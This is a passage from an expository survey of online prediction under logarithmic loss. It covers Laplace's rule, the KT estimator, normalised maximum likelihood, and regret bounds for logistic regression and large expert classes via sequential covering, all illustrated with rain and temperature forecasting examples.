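The best constant is the final frequency of wet days, but a forecaster who announces the frequency so far has infinite loss on every sequence except the all-wet and all-dry ones. Her loss becomes infinite the first time the weather changes, because she has given the new outcome probability zero. For example, if the first day is wet, she announces a 100% chance of rain for the second. If the second day is dry, her loss is infinite, while the best constant, 50%, has lost only 1.39 nats.

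Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, advise against this method for discrete data and recommend slightly smoothed frequencies instead. For temperatures that follow a bell curve of known width, they accept centring the forecast on the past average, because a bell curve gives every temperature a positive density.

### Laplace's rule

The forecaster can avoid zero probabilities by mixing all the constants. Suppose she spreads her prior weight evenly, so that the constants between 20% and 30% together have a weight of 0.1. The sum in the mixture's joint probability then becomes an integral:

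p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵐ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dθ = m! (n − m)! / (n + 1)!

Her daily forecasts are ratios of these joint probabilities, in which nearly everything cancels. If m of the first t days were rainy, she forecasts rain with probability

(m + 1) / (t + 2).

This is Laplace's rule. She forecasts as if she had seen one extra rainy day and one extra dry day. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Universal compression* reports that Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. IISc's *Lecture 6 Scribe Notes* (2014) credit Davisson with introducing the mixture into coding theory.

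The regret follows from counting. There are n!/(m!(n − m)!) sequences with m rainy days, so the formula for the joint probability gives them a total probability of 1/(n + 1), divided equally. The best constant, m/n, also gives them all the same probability, and their total cannot exceed one. It therefore gives each sequence at most n + 1 times the probability that Laplace's rule does, and

regret ≤ ln(n + 1).

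When every day is dry, only one sequence has that count, and the best constant gives it probability one. The regret is then exactly ln(n + 1), or 4.62 nats after 100 days.

### The KT estimator

Krichevsky and Trofimov's estimator, the KT estimator, adds half a day of each kind instead of a whole one. After m rainy days in t, it forecasts rain with probability

(m + 1/2) / (t + 1).

It is also a Bayesian mixture of the constants. Its prior is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))) is 0.64 at θ = 1/2 and 3.2 at θ = 0.01, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The joint probability is

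[1 × 3 × … × (2m − 1)] × [1 × 3 × … × (2(n − m) − 1)] / (2ⁿ n!),

where an empty product counts as 1. One more rainy day after t days multiplies this by (2m + 1)/(2(t + 1)), which is the KT forecast.

To bound the regret, start with n dry days. After t of them, the forecaster gives another dry day a probability of (t + 1/2)/(t + 1). The square of this fraction is at least t/(t + 1), because (t + 1/2)² is greater than t(t + 1). On the first day her probability is 1/2. If P is her joint probability for n dry days,

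P² ≥ 1/4 × 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/(4n).

So P is at least 1/(2√n). The best constant gives this sequence probability one, so her regret is at most (1/2) ln n + ln 2.

No sequence gives her a larger regret. Dividing the best constant's probability by the KT estimator's shows that the regret is a term that depends only on n, plus g(m) + g(n − m), where

g(m) = ln( mᵐ / (1 × 3 × … × (2m − 1)) ).

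Starting from g(0) = 0, the function g rises by 0, 0.288, 0.300 and 0.303 at its first four steps, and the steps keep growing towards 0.307. Replacing a day of the rarer kind with one of the more common kind therefore raises g for the more common kind by more than it lowers g for the rarer kind. The regret is largest when all the days are alike, and the bound (1/2) ln n + ln 2 holds on every sequence. After 100 days, the bound is 3.00 nats and the exact worst-case regret is 2.88.

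### Why extra weight near 0 and 1 halves the leading term

The mixture's regret depends on the combined prior weight of the constants that predict about as well as the best one. After n dry days, the best constant is 0%. A constant of 1/n assigns the record a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37, while constants much larger than 1/n assign it a probability of almost zero. The mixture therefore assigns the record a probability roughly equal to the prior weight between 0 and 1/n.

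Under the even prior this weight is 1/n, which leads to a regret of about ln n. Under the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior it is about 0.64/√n, so the regret grows as ½ ln n. For 100 days the weights are 1% and 6.4%.

When the record is more balanced, constants within about 1/√n of the observed frequency predict nearly as well as the best one. Both priors give that interval a weight proportional to 1/√n, so both rules have a regret of about (1/2) ln n. The even prior has too little weight only near the ends. The KT prior has more weight near the ends and therefore a lower density in the middle, which makes its regret about 0.45 nats higher than the even prior's when half the days are rainy. Over 100 days, Laplace's rule has the lower regret if between 12 and 88 of them are rainy.

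This explains why two sources appear to disagree. MIT OpenCourseWare states that the even prior achieves the leading term (1/2) ln n, whereas *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports that Krichevsky's estimator has half the error of Laplace's. The first statement holds when the chance of rain is not too close to 0 or 1, and the second compares guarantees that cover every chance of rain.

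Adding less than half a day of each kind does not improve the leading term of the worst-case regret. If a forecaster adds β days, her regret on n dry days grows like β ln n, but on balanced sequences it still grows like (1/2) ln n. The best β depends slightly on her aim. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) considers a forecaster who has already seen a long record and wants a low expected excess loss on the next outcome alone. For two outcomes, the best β is then about 0.509.

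### Shtarkov's sum and the minimax forecaster

The KT estimator has a smaller worst-case regret than Laplace's rule, but is it the smallest possible? For each sequence y, write M(y) for the probability that the best constant gives it. These probabilities can't serve as forecasts, because they add up to more than one. Each sequence gets the constant that suits it best, and no single expert matches them all. Their total over all sequences is the Shtarkov sum,

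S = Σ M(y).

Dividing M(y) by S gives a joint distribution, p(y) = M(y)/S. This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) forecaster. Its regret is ln( M(y)/p(y) ) = ln S on every sequence.

NML is optimal because it has the same regret, ln S, on every sequence. Any other joint distribution q must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, since both distributions sum to one. On that sequence, the regret of q is greater than ln S. The minimax regret is therefore exactly ln S, and as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out, NML is the only forecaster that achieves it.

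Shtarkov's argument works for any class of experts whose sum S is finite. A class with a single expert has S = 1 and a minimax regret of zero. If N experts are each certain of a different sequence, S = N and the minimax regret is again ln N. For the two nearly identical experts in the previous section, S is barely above 1 and the minimax regret is about 0.4/√n nats.

### Two days in full

With two days there are four sequences:

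| Outcomes | Best constant | Its probability | Laplace | KT | NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, wet | 100% | 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| wet, dry | 50% | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| dry, wet | 50% | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| dry, dry | 0% | 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shtarkov sum is 2.5. Dividing each best constant's probability by the probability in a forecaster's column, and taking the logarithm, gives these regrets in nats:

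| Outcomes | Laplace | KT | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days alike | 1.099 | 0.981 | 0.916 |
| One wet, one dry | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

All three forecasters give rain a probability of 50% on the first evening. If the first day is wet, each one's next forecast of rain is its original probability of two wet days divided by 1/2, which gives 0.667 for Laplace's rule, 0.75 for the KT estimator and 0.8 for NML. A higher forecast lowers the regret if the second day is also wet and raises it if the second day is dry. The two regrets are equal at 0.8.

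NML's loss is 0.18 nats lower than that of Laplace's rule if the days are alike and 0.51 nats higher if they differ. A forecaster who expects changeable weather would do better with Laplace's rule. NML is the best choice only for someone who wants to minimize worst-case regret and has no opinion about which sequences are likely.

### A hundred days

The differences between KT and NML remain small over longer games. For 100 days, the regrets in nats are:

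| Rainy days | Best constant's loss | Laplace | KT | NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.62 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 3.62 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 32.51 | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.58 |
| 50 | 69.31 | 2.08 | 2.53 | 2.58 |

*Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) describes the KT estimator as strictly worse than NML for any finite number of rounds, and proposes a family of predictors that lies between them. The KT estimator does have a higher worst-case regret, but it reaches that worst case on only two sequences, all dry and all wet. On every other sequence of 100 days, its regret is between 0.01 and 0.05 nats lower than NML's.

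A small change to the prior removes most of the gap. Suppose the forecaster puts 2% of the weight on "always 0%", 2% on "always 100%", and 96% on the KT prior. She then gives 100 dry days a probability of 0.96 × 0.0563 + 0.02 = 0.074, so her regret is 2.60. On sequences with both kinds of weather, the two extreme forecasts contribute nothing, and her regret is −ln 0.96 = 0.04 higher than with the KT prior alone. Her worst-case regret is now 2.61, compared with 2.58 for NML.

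### How the minimax regret grows

All sequences with m rainy days have the same best constant, so we can group them. The Shtarkov sum becomes a sum of n + 1 terms, and the term for m is the probability that the expert m/n gives to exactly m rainy days. For large n, the normal approximation puts this probability at about 1/√(2πnθ(1 − θ)), where θ = m/n. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

S ≈ √(n/(2π)) × ∫₀¹ dθ/√(θ(1 − θ)) = √(n/(2π)) × π = √(πn/2).

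The minimax regret is therefore about (1/2) ln(πn/2). For 100 days this gives 2.53 nats, close to the exact 2.58. Over 10,000 days, the minimax regret is 4.84 nats.

The KT estimator's worst-case regret grows like (1/2) ln(πn), so its excess over the minimax regret approaches (1/2) ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, trace this excess to sequences whose best constant is at or near 0 or 1. They describe how extra prior weight near 0 and 1 brings the worst-case regret down to the minimax level as n grows. The 2% weights in the 100-day example work the same way, though such weights must shrink slowly as the game gets longer.

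### Families with k parameters

The constant forecasts have one parameter, θ. An expert who gives one probability of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day has two. For many smooth families with k parameters, the minimax regret is

(k/2) ln(n/(2π)) + ln ∫ √(det J(θ)) dθ

plus a term that tends to zero. Here J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly a change in the parameters becomes visible in the data. With one parameter, the KL divergence between neighbouring experts θ and θ + ε is about J(θ)ε²/2 per round. With several parameters, J(θ) is a matrix, and det J(θ) is its determinant. For the chance of rain, J(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and 101 at θ = 0.01. The integral of its square root is π, which gives (1/2) ln(πn/2) again.

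A rough count explains the leading term. Haussler and colleagues recall Rissanen's finding that a forecaster loses almost nothing by rounding each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n. With k parameters, this leaves a list of about n^(k/2) experts, and the bound for finite lists gives ln n^(k/2) = (k/2) ln n. The constant needs a finer analysis, because nearby experts are easier to tell apart where the Fisher information is high, so the list needs more of them there. The integral accounts for this by measuring the size of the family in terms of distinguishable experts.

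The same formula shows which prior to use. Away from the edges of the parameter range, a mixture with a smooth prior density w has a regret of about

(k/2) ln(n/(2π)) + ln( √(det J(θ)) / w(θ) )

on a sequence whose best parameter is θ, in families such as the constant forecasts. This regret is the same for every θ only if w is proportional to √(det J(θ)), the Jeffreys prior. For the chance of rain, that is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The Jeffreys prior also answers an old objection to Laplace's even prior. A forecaster who claims to know nothing could just as well spread her weight evenly over θ¹⁰, the chance of ten rainy days in a row, and she would then forecast differently. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the Jeffreys prior gives the same forecasts whichever quantity she starts from.

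If each day can be rainy, snowy or dry, a constant forecast has two parameters and the integral is 2π. The minimax regret is therefore about ln n, or 9.2 nats over 10,000 days. The KT estimator for three outcomes again adds half a day to the count of each outcome, so after t days it forecasts each with probability (times seen + 1/2)/(t + 3/2).

A forecaster who compares classes by their leading terms alone could greatly overestimate the regret against a class with many parameters. For example, a constant forecast over 101 outcomes has 100 parameters, so for 10,000 rounds (k/2) ln n is 461 nats. The full formula gives only about 280 nats, because the constant is about −181.

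### Who proved the law, and under what conditions

Rissanen established the (k/2) ln n law in coding theory. In *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, he proved a lower bound on code length, and hence on total log loss. He then used Fisher information to obtain the constant term in *Fisher information and stochastic complexity* (1996). He mainly assumes that the best-fitting parameters obey the central limit theorem, meaning their errors approach a bell curve as n grows. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, he also assumes that the Fisher information stays above some positive level.

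Clarke and Barron studied redundancy, the average-case counterpart of regret. They assumed that rounds are independent and identically distributed, with parameters in a closed region away from the edges of their range. Their minimax redundancy is k/2 nats smaller than the minimax regret, where k is the number of parameters. Regret is a slightly harder standard because the best parameters in hindsight fit the data better than the true ones by this amount on average.

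Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, found the best constant in the regret bound for arbitrary sequences. For fixed forecasts over any finite set of outcomes, their result covers all probabilities from 0 to 1, inclusive. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that Freund's 1996 analysis of two outcomes also covers the full range.

Outside exponential families (those in which a fixed set of averages summarises the data), a Jeffreys mixture's regret can stay above the minimax value even for parameters away from the edges. Takeuchi and Barron show that this can happen on sequences whose information about the parameter differs from the Fisher information. No other prior over the same family solves the problem, so they give a small weight to a slightly larger family that fits these sequences better. The resulting mixture achieves the minimax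 regret as n grows.

Sometimes the conditions are hard to check. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider experts who forecast a weighted average of all past outcomes, with one parameter that sets how quickly the weights decline with age. Proving a central limit theorem for the best parameter would be very difficult. If every forecast stays between 1% and 99%, their method gives a bound of (1/2) ln n plus lower-order terms, which comes to 16.3 nats over 10,000 days. The leading term accounts for only 4.6 of these, so the bound has the right growth rate but a large constant.

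The law also fails for classes that no fixed number of parameters can describe. In a renewal process, the gaps between rainy days are independent and follow one unknown distribution. That distribution needs a separate probability for each possible gap length, and gaps can be arbitrarily long. Jia and colleagues cite a 1996 result that the minimax regret for renewal processes grows like √n.

### NML needs to know how long the game will last

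Although NML has the lowest possible worst-case regret, forecasters often prefer a mixture, partly because NML requires n to be known before the first forecast. After one rainy day, NML gives rain a probability of 0.80 in a two-day game, 0.78 in a ten-day game and 0.76 in a hundred-day game. The KT estimator gives 0.75 in all three. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the NML distributions for different n are incompatible, so no single rule for daily forecasts produces them all.

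Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, call NML a batch strategy for this reason. They propose alternatives, some of which do not need n, and report better results on finite sequences than with Xie and Barron's earlier method. In *Conditional NML Universal Models*, Rissanen and Roos change the normalisation so that the forecasts form a single process that can continue indefinitely. One way to do this is to treat every day as the last. The forecaster adds a wet day to the record, finds the probability that the best constant for that extended record gives it, and does the same with a dry day. She then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. After one wet day they are 1 and 0.25 before rescaling, so she forecasts rain with probability 0.8. After two wet days she forecasts 0.87.

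For constant forecasts, the choice between these rules has little practical importance. The KT estimator does not require knowing n, and its worst-case regret is at most 0.35 nats above the minimax value for every n. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows a similar result for coding in general, where normalised maximum likelihood, mixtures and step-by-step predictive codes agree to within terms that vanish as the data grow.

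### NML can be costly to compute

To make one NML forecast, the forecaster must add up M(y) over every possible continuation of the record. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, note that a direct calculation with two outcomes needs up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 days. Grouping sequences by their number of rainy days makes the calculation easy for constant forecasts, but most classes have no comparable shortcut.

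Barron and colleagues found another way to simplify the calculation when a few numbers summarise the data. For n days, they write NML exactly as a mixture of only n + 1 constant forecasts. For two days, these can be 0%, 50% and 100%, with prior weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wet day rules out the 0% forecast, and Bayes' rule gives the other two weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The next forecast is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, as before.

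For longer games, some of the weights may have to be negative. With evenly spaced constants, this happens in games of ten days or more, and the weights become very large as n grows. The resulting forecasts are still ordinary probabilities, since the negative numbers appear only in the intermediate arithmetic. Spacing the constants more closely near 0 and 1 gave nearly equal weights, apart from larger ones at the two ends.

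### When the Shtarkov sum is infinite

For some classes, NML does not exist. Suppose the forecaster predicts a temperature instead of rain, and each expert always announces a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, centred on its own temperature θ. Whatever the temperature turns out to be, some expert's curve peaks there, with a density of 0.399. The Shtarkov sum becomes an integral of 0.399 over the whole number line, which is infinite after a single day, so no forecaster can guarantee finite regret. Grünwald and Roos write that the same problem affects nearly every parametric family whose outcomes have no upper or lower limit.

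The forecaster can restrict the class to experts whose centres lie between −A and A. The integral for one day is then 1 + 2A/√(2π), and with A = 20 degrees the minimax regret is 2.83 nats. But she has to choose A in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover experts whose centres lie outside that range.

A gentler remedy weights the experts instead of excluding some of them. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) calls the weight v(θ) a luckiness function. The forecaster replaces M(y) by the largest value of v(θ) times expert θ's probability (or density) for y, and then normalises as before. If S now denotes the new sum or integral,

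her total loss ≤ expert θ's total loss + ln(1/v(θ)) + ln S.

This bound resembles the one for a mixture with unequal prior weights, except that the values of v need not sum to one. For one day's temperature and v(θ) = e^(−θ²/2), S is √2. Her regret is at most 0.35 nats against the expert centred on 0 degrees and 4.85 against the one centred on 3. The bound is finite for every expert, but it grows as the expert's centre moves away from 0, the value she favoured.

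If the forecaster has no favourite value, she can treat the first few observations as given and compete only on the rest. Barron and colleagues show that this often makes the integral finite. One observation is enough in the temperature example. If the first day's temperature is y, her forecast for a second and final day is a bell curve centred on y with a variance of 2 instead of 1, which allows for her uncertainty about the centre. The guarantee then covers only her losses from the second day onwards.

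## Side information and large classes of predictors

A forecaster usually knows more than the past weather. Before each forecast, she and the experts may see a barometer reading or a satellite picture. We write xₜ for this side information on day t. An expert is now a function that turns xₜ into a probability of rain, and the definition of regret stays the same.

In the strictest form of the game, an adversary picks each xₜ after seeing all earlier forecasts and outcomes. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Binary Alphabets and Large Classes of Experts*, note that this setting includes the earlier games. An expert can be any forecasting rule if xₜ is the full record of past outcomes, while the experts are finite-memory rules if xₜ is only the last few outcomes.

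### Logistic regression with one set of weights

Suppose xₜ consists of k measurements, scaled so that the sum of their squares is at most 1. In logistic regression an expert multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and forecasts rain with probability

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −5 gives 0.7%. The class contains every vector of k weights whose length is at most B, so B limits how close the experts' probabilities can get to 0% or 100%.

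The obvious strategy, which learning theorists call proper, is to keep one weight vector, update it after each outcome and use it for the next forecast. Two standard algorithms of this kind have regret of order B√n and ke^B ln n, so regret grows quickly with n for the first and exponentially with B for the second. In 2012 McMahan and Streeter asked whether some algorithm could have regret that grows as ln n and only modestly with B.

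Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, proved that as long as n is at most of order e^B, any proper forecaster has worst-case regret at least of order √(Bn) with two or more weights, and of order B^(2/3) n^(1/3) with one. This is because the loss is nearly linear in z when a forecast is confidently wrong, and nearly flat when it is confidently right. They construct two random sources of weather that are hard to tell apart. Around the good weight vectors, the expected loss is almost linear under both sources but slopes in opposite directions, so a vector that suits one source does badly on the other. Absolute loss has regret of order √n for a similar reason.

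These results describe how regret grows, and the regret itself can be small. In the one-weight proof the constant is 1/4000, so for B = 10 and 10,000 days the lower bound on regret is only 0.025 nats. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of the kind McMahan and Streeter wanted, but it doesn't show that proper algorithms do badly on ordinary data.

### Logistic regression with a mixture

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoid the lower bound by letting the forecaster use more than a single weight vector. She announces a Bayesian mixture of the predictions of all the vectors in the class, with a uniform prior over them.

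An average of logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve. For example, with one measurement x, the equal average of the curves with weights 0 and 10 forecasts 75% when x = 1 and 62% when x = 0.1. A single curve with weight 1.1 matches the first forecast but gives 53% for the second, and one with weight 4.7 matches the second but gives 99% for the first. A forecaster who is allowed to announce such averaged probabilities is called improper, and her regret is of order k ln(Bn/k).

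A short calculation shows where this rate comes from. Shrink the whole set of weight vectors towards the best one, until it is a fraction s of its original width. The shrunken set has prior weight sᵏ, and each vector in it is within 2Bs of the best. Moving the weights by that distance changes the loss by at most 2Bs a day. The mixture's regret is therefore at most k ln(1/s) + 2Bsn, and choosing s = k/(2Bn) gives

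regret ≤ k ln(2Bn/k) + k.

For 10 weights, B = 10 and 10,000 days, this is 109 nats. The growth rates compare as follows for the same numbers, ignoring constant factors:

| Forecaster | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, gradient descent | B√n | 1,000 |
| One vector, Newton steps | ke^B ln n | 2,000,000 |
| One vector, lower bound | √(Bn) | 316 |
| Mixture | k ln(Bn/k) | 92 |

For smooth families such as this one, *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2022) lowers the leading term to (k/2) ln(n/k), which agrees with the (k/2) ln n law for families without side information.

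The mixture takes a lot of computation. Foster and colleagues show that sampling methods can approximate it in polynomial time, but they say the algorithm is not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) therefore looks for an improper method that needs less computation.

### Why the weights need a limit

The bound still grows with ln B, and Foster and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable for most values of B. A game with a single humidity reading between 0 and 1 shows the problem with leaving B unlimited. Each expert has a threshold and predicts rain with certainty if the humidity is above it and a dry day with certainty if the humidity is below it. Logistic regression with one weight on humidity and another on a constant comes arbitrarily close to such experts as B grows.

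On the first evening the adversary shows a humidity of 1/2 and then picks whichever outcome the forecaster thought less likely. If it rains, the next reading is 1/4, and if it stays dry, the next is 3/4. The adversary repeats this each day, halving the interval of thresholds that fit the outcomes so far. Some threshold fits every outcome, so the best expert has zero loss. The forecaster loses at least ln 2 every day, so her regret after n days is at least n ln 2, which is what she would get by always forecasting 50%.

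Each expert in this class has only one parameter, so the number of parameters can't explain why the class is impossible to learn. Other classes have no useful parameter count.

### Covering a class with a short list

Suppose an expert can be any 1-Lipschitz function of humidity, meaning that its forecast changes by no more than the humidity does. There are infinitely many such functions, but many are nearly identical, so a finite list can approximate them all.

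We can build a list accurate to within 0.1 by dividing the humidity scale into ten equal cells and having each representative forecast a multiple of 0.1 in each cell. An expert's rounded forecast moves by at most one step from one cell to the next, so there are 11 choices for the first cell and three for each of the other nine, giving 11 × 3⁹, or about 217,000, representatives. The covering number at scale 0.1 is the size of the smallest list with this accuracy, and its logarithm is the entropy of the class at that scale (a different quantity from the entropy of a distribution). The entropy here is therefore at most 12.3. At scale 0.01, the same construction gives 113. The entropy grows in proportion to 1/γ at scale γ.

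A list of predictors chosen before the game may be far longer than necessary. In an example from Rakhlin and Sridharan, each of 2ⁿ experts is assigned its own n-day weather sequence. The expert forecasts rain with probability 1/2 as long as the actual record matches its sequence, and 1/4 from then on. Any list that approximates these experts on all possible records at once needs at least 2^(n/2) members. But on the record that occurs, every expert forecasts 1/2 up to some day and 1/4 afterwards. There are only n such patterns, so a mixture of n rules, one for each pattern, has a regret of at most ln n. For 100 days this bound is 4.6 nats, even though there are about 10³⁰ experts.

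A sequential cover is defined for a fixed plan, which specifies the xₜ the adversary will show after each possible record of outcomes. For every expert and every record, the cover must contain a representative that stays within γ of the expert on each day of that record. The same expert may have different representatives on different records. Sequential entropy is the logarithm of the smallest cover's size, under the plan that makes that size largest.

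In the threshold game, each representative can match the outcomes along only one of the 2ⁿ records, so the sequential entropy is n ln 2. More generally, Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that when the set of possible side information stays fixed, a forecaster can make regret per round tend to zero if and only if a related measure of sequential complexity is finite at every scale.

### The steep slope near zero

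The remaining step is to derive a rate of regret from the entropy. If the forecaster mixes the representatives, her regret is at most the logarithm of the list's length plus the difference in loss between the best expert and its representative. For a loss with a bounded slope, that difference would be at most a constant times γ a day, but the slope of log loss is unbounded as the probability given to the outcome approaches zero. If it rains, a forecast of 0.50 instead of 0.51 adds 0.02 nats of loss, a forecast of 0.01 instead of 0.02 adds 0.69, and a forecast of 0 instead of 0.01 makes the loss infinite.

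Rakhlin and Sridharan deal with this by clipping all forecasts to lie between δ and 1 − δ. This limits the slope to 1/δ, but can add up to 2nδ to the regret. In a simple version of the argument, rounding and clipping together add about nγ/δ + 2nδ, which is of order n√γ for the best choice of δ. Balancing this against an entropy of 1/γ gives a regret of order n^(2/3) for the humidity experts. Rakhlin and Sridharan reduce the added regret by combining covers at many scales, a technique called chaining. For experts whose forecasts never decrease from one day to the next, they obtain n^(3/5). They suspected that clipping was too crude, and left the optimal rates open.

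Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, remove the clipping. The slope of −ln q has size 1/q and its second derivative is 1/q², so wherever the loss is steep, it is also strongly curved. Self-concordance is a precise version of this property, which limits how fast the curvature can change. If q is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome, f is the expert's, and z = (f − q)/q, it gives

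ln(f/q) ≤ z − ( |z| − ln(1 + |z|) ).

The left side is the expert's gain over the forecaster. Bilodeau and his co-authors first use a minimax theorem to recast the game so that each outcome is random and the forecaster knows its distribution. Then z is zero on average, and the bracket is a penalty that offsets an expert's lucky gains. The steep slopes also become harmless on average. A slope of 1/q occurs only with probability q, so the expected slope is

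q × 1/q + (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q) = 2,

however small q is. The resulting bound on minimax regret is 4nγ plus about 3.2 times the sequential entropy at scale γ, for whichever γ makes the total smallest.

If the entropy grows like γ^(−p), where p is now an exponent and not a probability, the best γ is about n^(−1/(p+1)) and the regret is at most of order

n^(p/(p+1)).

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this rate is exact for 1-Lipschitz functions of p measurements. The rate is √n for humidity alone, n^(2/3) for two measurements and n^(5/6) for five. Over 10,000 days, these are 100, 464 and 2,154 before constant factors, whereas always forecasting 50% keeps regret to at most 6,931. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a forecaster who assumes only this weak kind of smoothness and has more than a few measurements.

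The proof shows that a good forecaster exists without constructing her. Wu and colleagues supply an algorithm with a simpler argument. They replace each representative's forecast g by (g + γ)/(1 + 2γ), which moves it slightly towards 1/2. An expert within γ of g gives rain a probability of at most g + γ, which is 1 + 2γ times the new forecast. The same holds for a dry day. The expert therefore gains at most ln(1 + 2γ) a day, and a Bayesian mixture of the adjusted representatives has

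regret ≤ 2nγ + ln(number of representatives).

With the cover built above and γ = 1/135, the humidity forecaster's regret over 10,000 days is at most about 300 nats, or 0.03 nats a day. Wu and colleagues show that the constants 2 and 1 can't be lowered in a bound of this form. But the algorithm needs a list of rules that works for every sequence of side information, and such a list may be longer than a sequential cover.

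### Equal entropy, different regret

Sequential entropy doesn't fully determine how difficult a class is, and better constants in the bounds can't change that. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude this from a class of linear experts on which their bound is too high. In *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) compare that class with another whose entropy grows at the same rate. In both, the side information x and the weights w are vectors of length at most 1, with any number of coordinates. The linear class forecasts (1 + w·x)/2, where w·x is the weighted sum, and the other class forecasts |w·x|. Both entropies grow like γ⁻², which gives a regret bound of n^(2/3). Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is √n for the linear class and n^(2/3) for the other.

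A simple choice of side information shows why they differ. Suppose that on day t, x has a 1 for measurement t and zeros elsewhere, so that wₜ alone determines that day's forecast. The squares of the weights add up to at most 1.

- In the first class, an expert's gain over "always 50%" is at most the sum of ln(1 + |wₜ|), which is at most √n. Over 1,000 days this is 32 nats.
- In the second class, some expert can give rain a probability of 1/√m on the m days when it rains and zero on all the others. It gives that record a probability of m^(−m/2). There are so many records with m rainy days that, for m near 37, the Shtarkov sum forces a regret of at least about 55 nats over 1,000 days.

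The second class can forecast probabilities at or near zero on most days. Small differences matter most to log loss in that range, but ordinary sequential entropy gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight at every probability.

Liu, Attias and Roy also find an exact formula for minimax regret. Once we fix the adversary's plan, each expert assigns a joint probability to every sequence of outcomes, so we can calculate the Shtarkov sum as in the game without side information. This sum is called the contextual Shtarkov sum, and the minimax regret is the logarithm of its largest value over all plans.

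In the two-day threshold game, the first reading under the plan is 1/2, and the second is 1/4 after rain or 3/4 after a dry day. Each of the four sequences fits some threshold, so the sum is 4 and the regret is ln 4. If the forecaster had known two fixed readings in advance, no threshold could have fitted rain at the lower reading and a dry day at the higher one, so the sum would have been 3.

The optimal forecaster is called contextual NML. After seeing xₜ, she calculates the largest contextual Shtarkov sum that could follow each possible outcome, and forecasts in proportion to these numbers. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) lists it among the variants of NML that allow side information to depend on earlier events. The formula is exact but hard to evaluate, since a plan for n days specifies side information for 2ⁿ − 1 situations, so entropy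 bounds remain useful as estimates. Liu and colleagues use the formula to derive, in a few lines, a bound of n ln(1 + 2γ) plus the sequential entropy, which improves on both earlier bounds.

### Measuring distance between square roots

Jia and colleagues also use a cover, but they measure distance by comparing the square roots of the probabilities of rain and of a dry day. On this scale 0.50 and 0.51 differ by 0.007, while 0 and 0.01 differ by 0.1. Differences near zero count for more, as log loss requires, but they stay finite, whereas with logarithms the distance from 0 to 0.01 would be infinite.

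A difference of α between square roots costs roughly α² in expected log loss, up to logarithmic factors. If the square-root entropy grows like α^(−p), balancing nα² against α^(−p) suggests a regret of order

n^(p/(p+2)).

Jia and colleagues prove this rate for p up to 2, again up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound for every class with such an entropy, so in this range square-root entropy does determine how minimax regret grows.

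The p in the new rate and the p in n^(p/(p+1)) refer to different entropies, so comparing the formulas at the same p does not show that the new rate is better. Changing the measure of distance can leave a class's exponent unchanged or increase it by up to a factor of two. The humidity experts' exponent doubles from 1 to 2 because they can differ by small amounts near zero, so both formulas give √n. Putting the old exponent into the new formula would give n^(1/3), which is impossible for this class.

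| Experts | Ordinary exponent | Its bound | Square-root exponent | Its bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz in humidity | 1 | n^(1/2) | 2 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| (1 + w·x)/2 | 2 | n^(2/3) | 2 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| 1-Lipschitz in two measurements | 2 | n^(2/3) | 4 | n^(3/4) | n^(2/3) |

As the last row shows, the new method is no longer exact when p exceeds 2. The upper bound is then n^((p−1)/p), while the general lower bound is still n^(p/(p+2)). At p = 4 these are n^(3/4) and n^(2/3). Jia and colleagues show that some classes attain the upper bound, including classes whose forecasts all lie between 7/16 and 9/16. The Lipschitz class in the table attains the lower bound, so square-root entropy alone can't determine the rate for p above 2.

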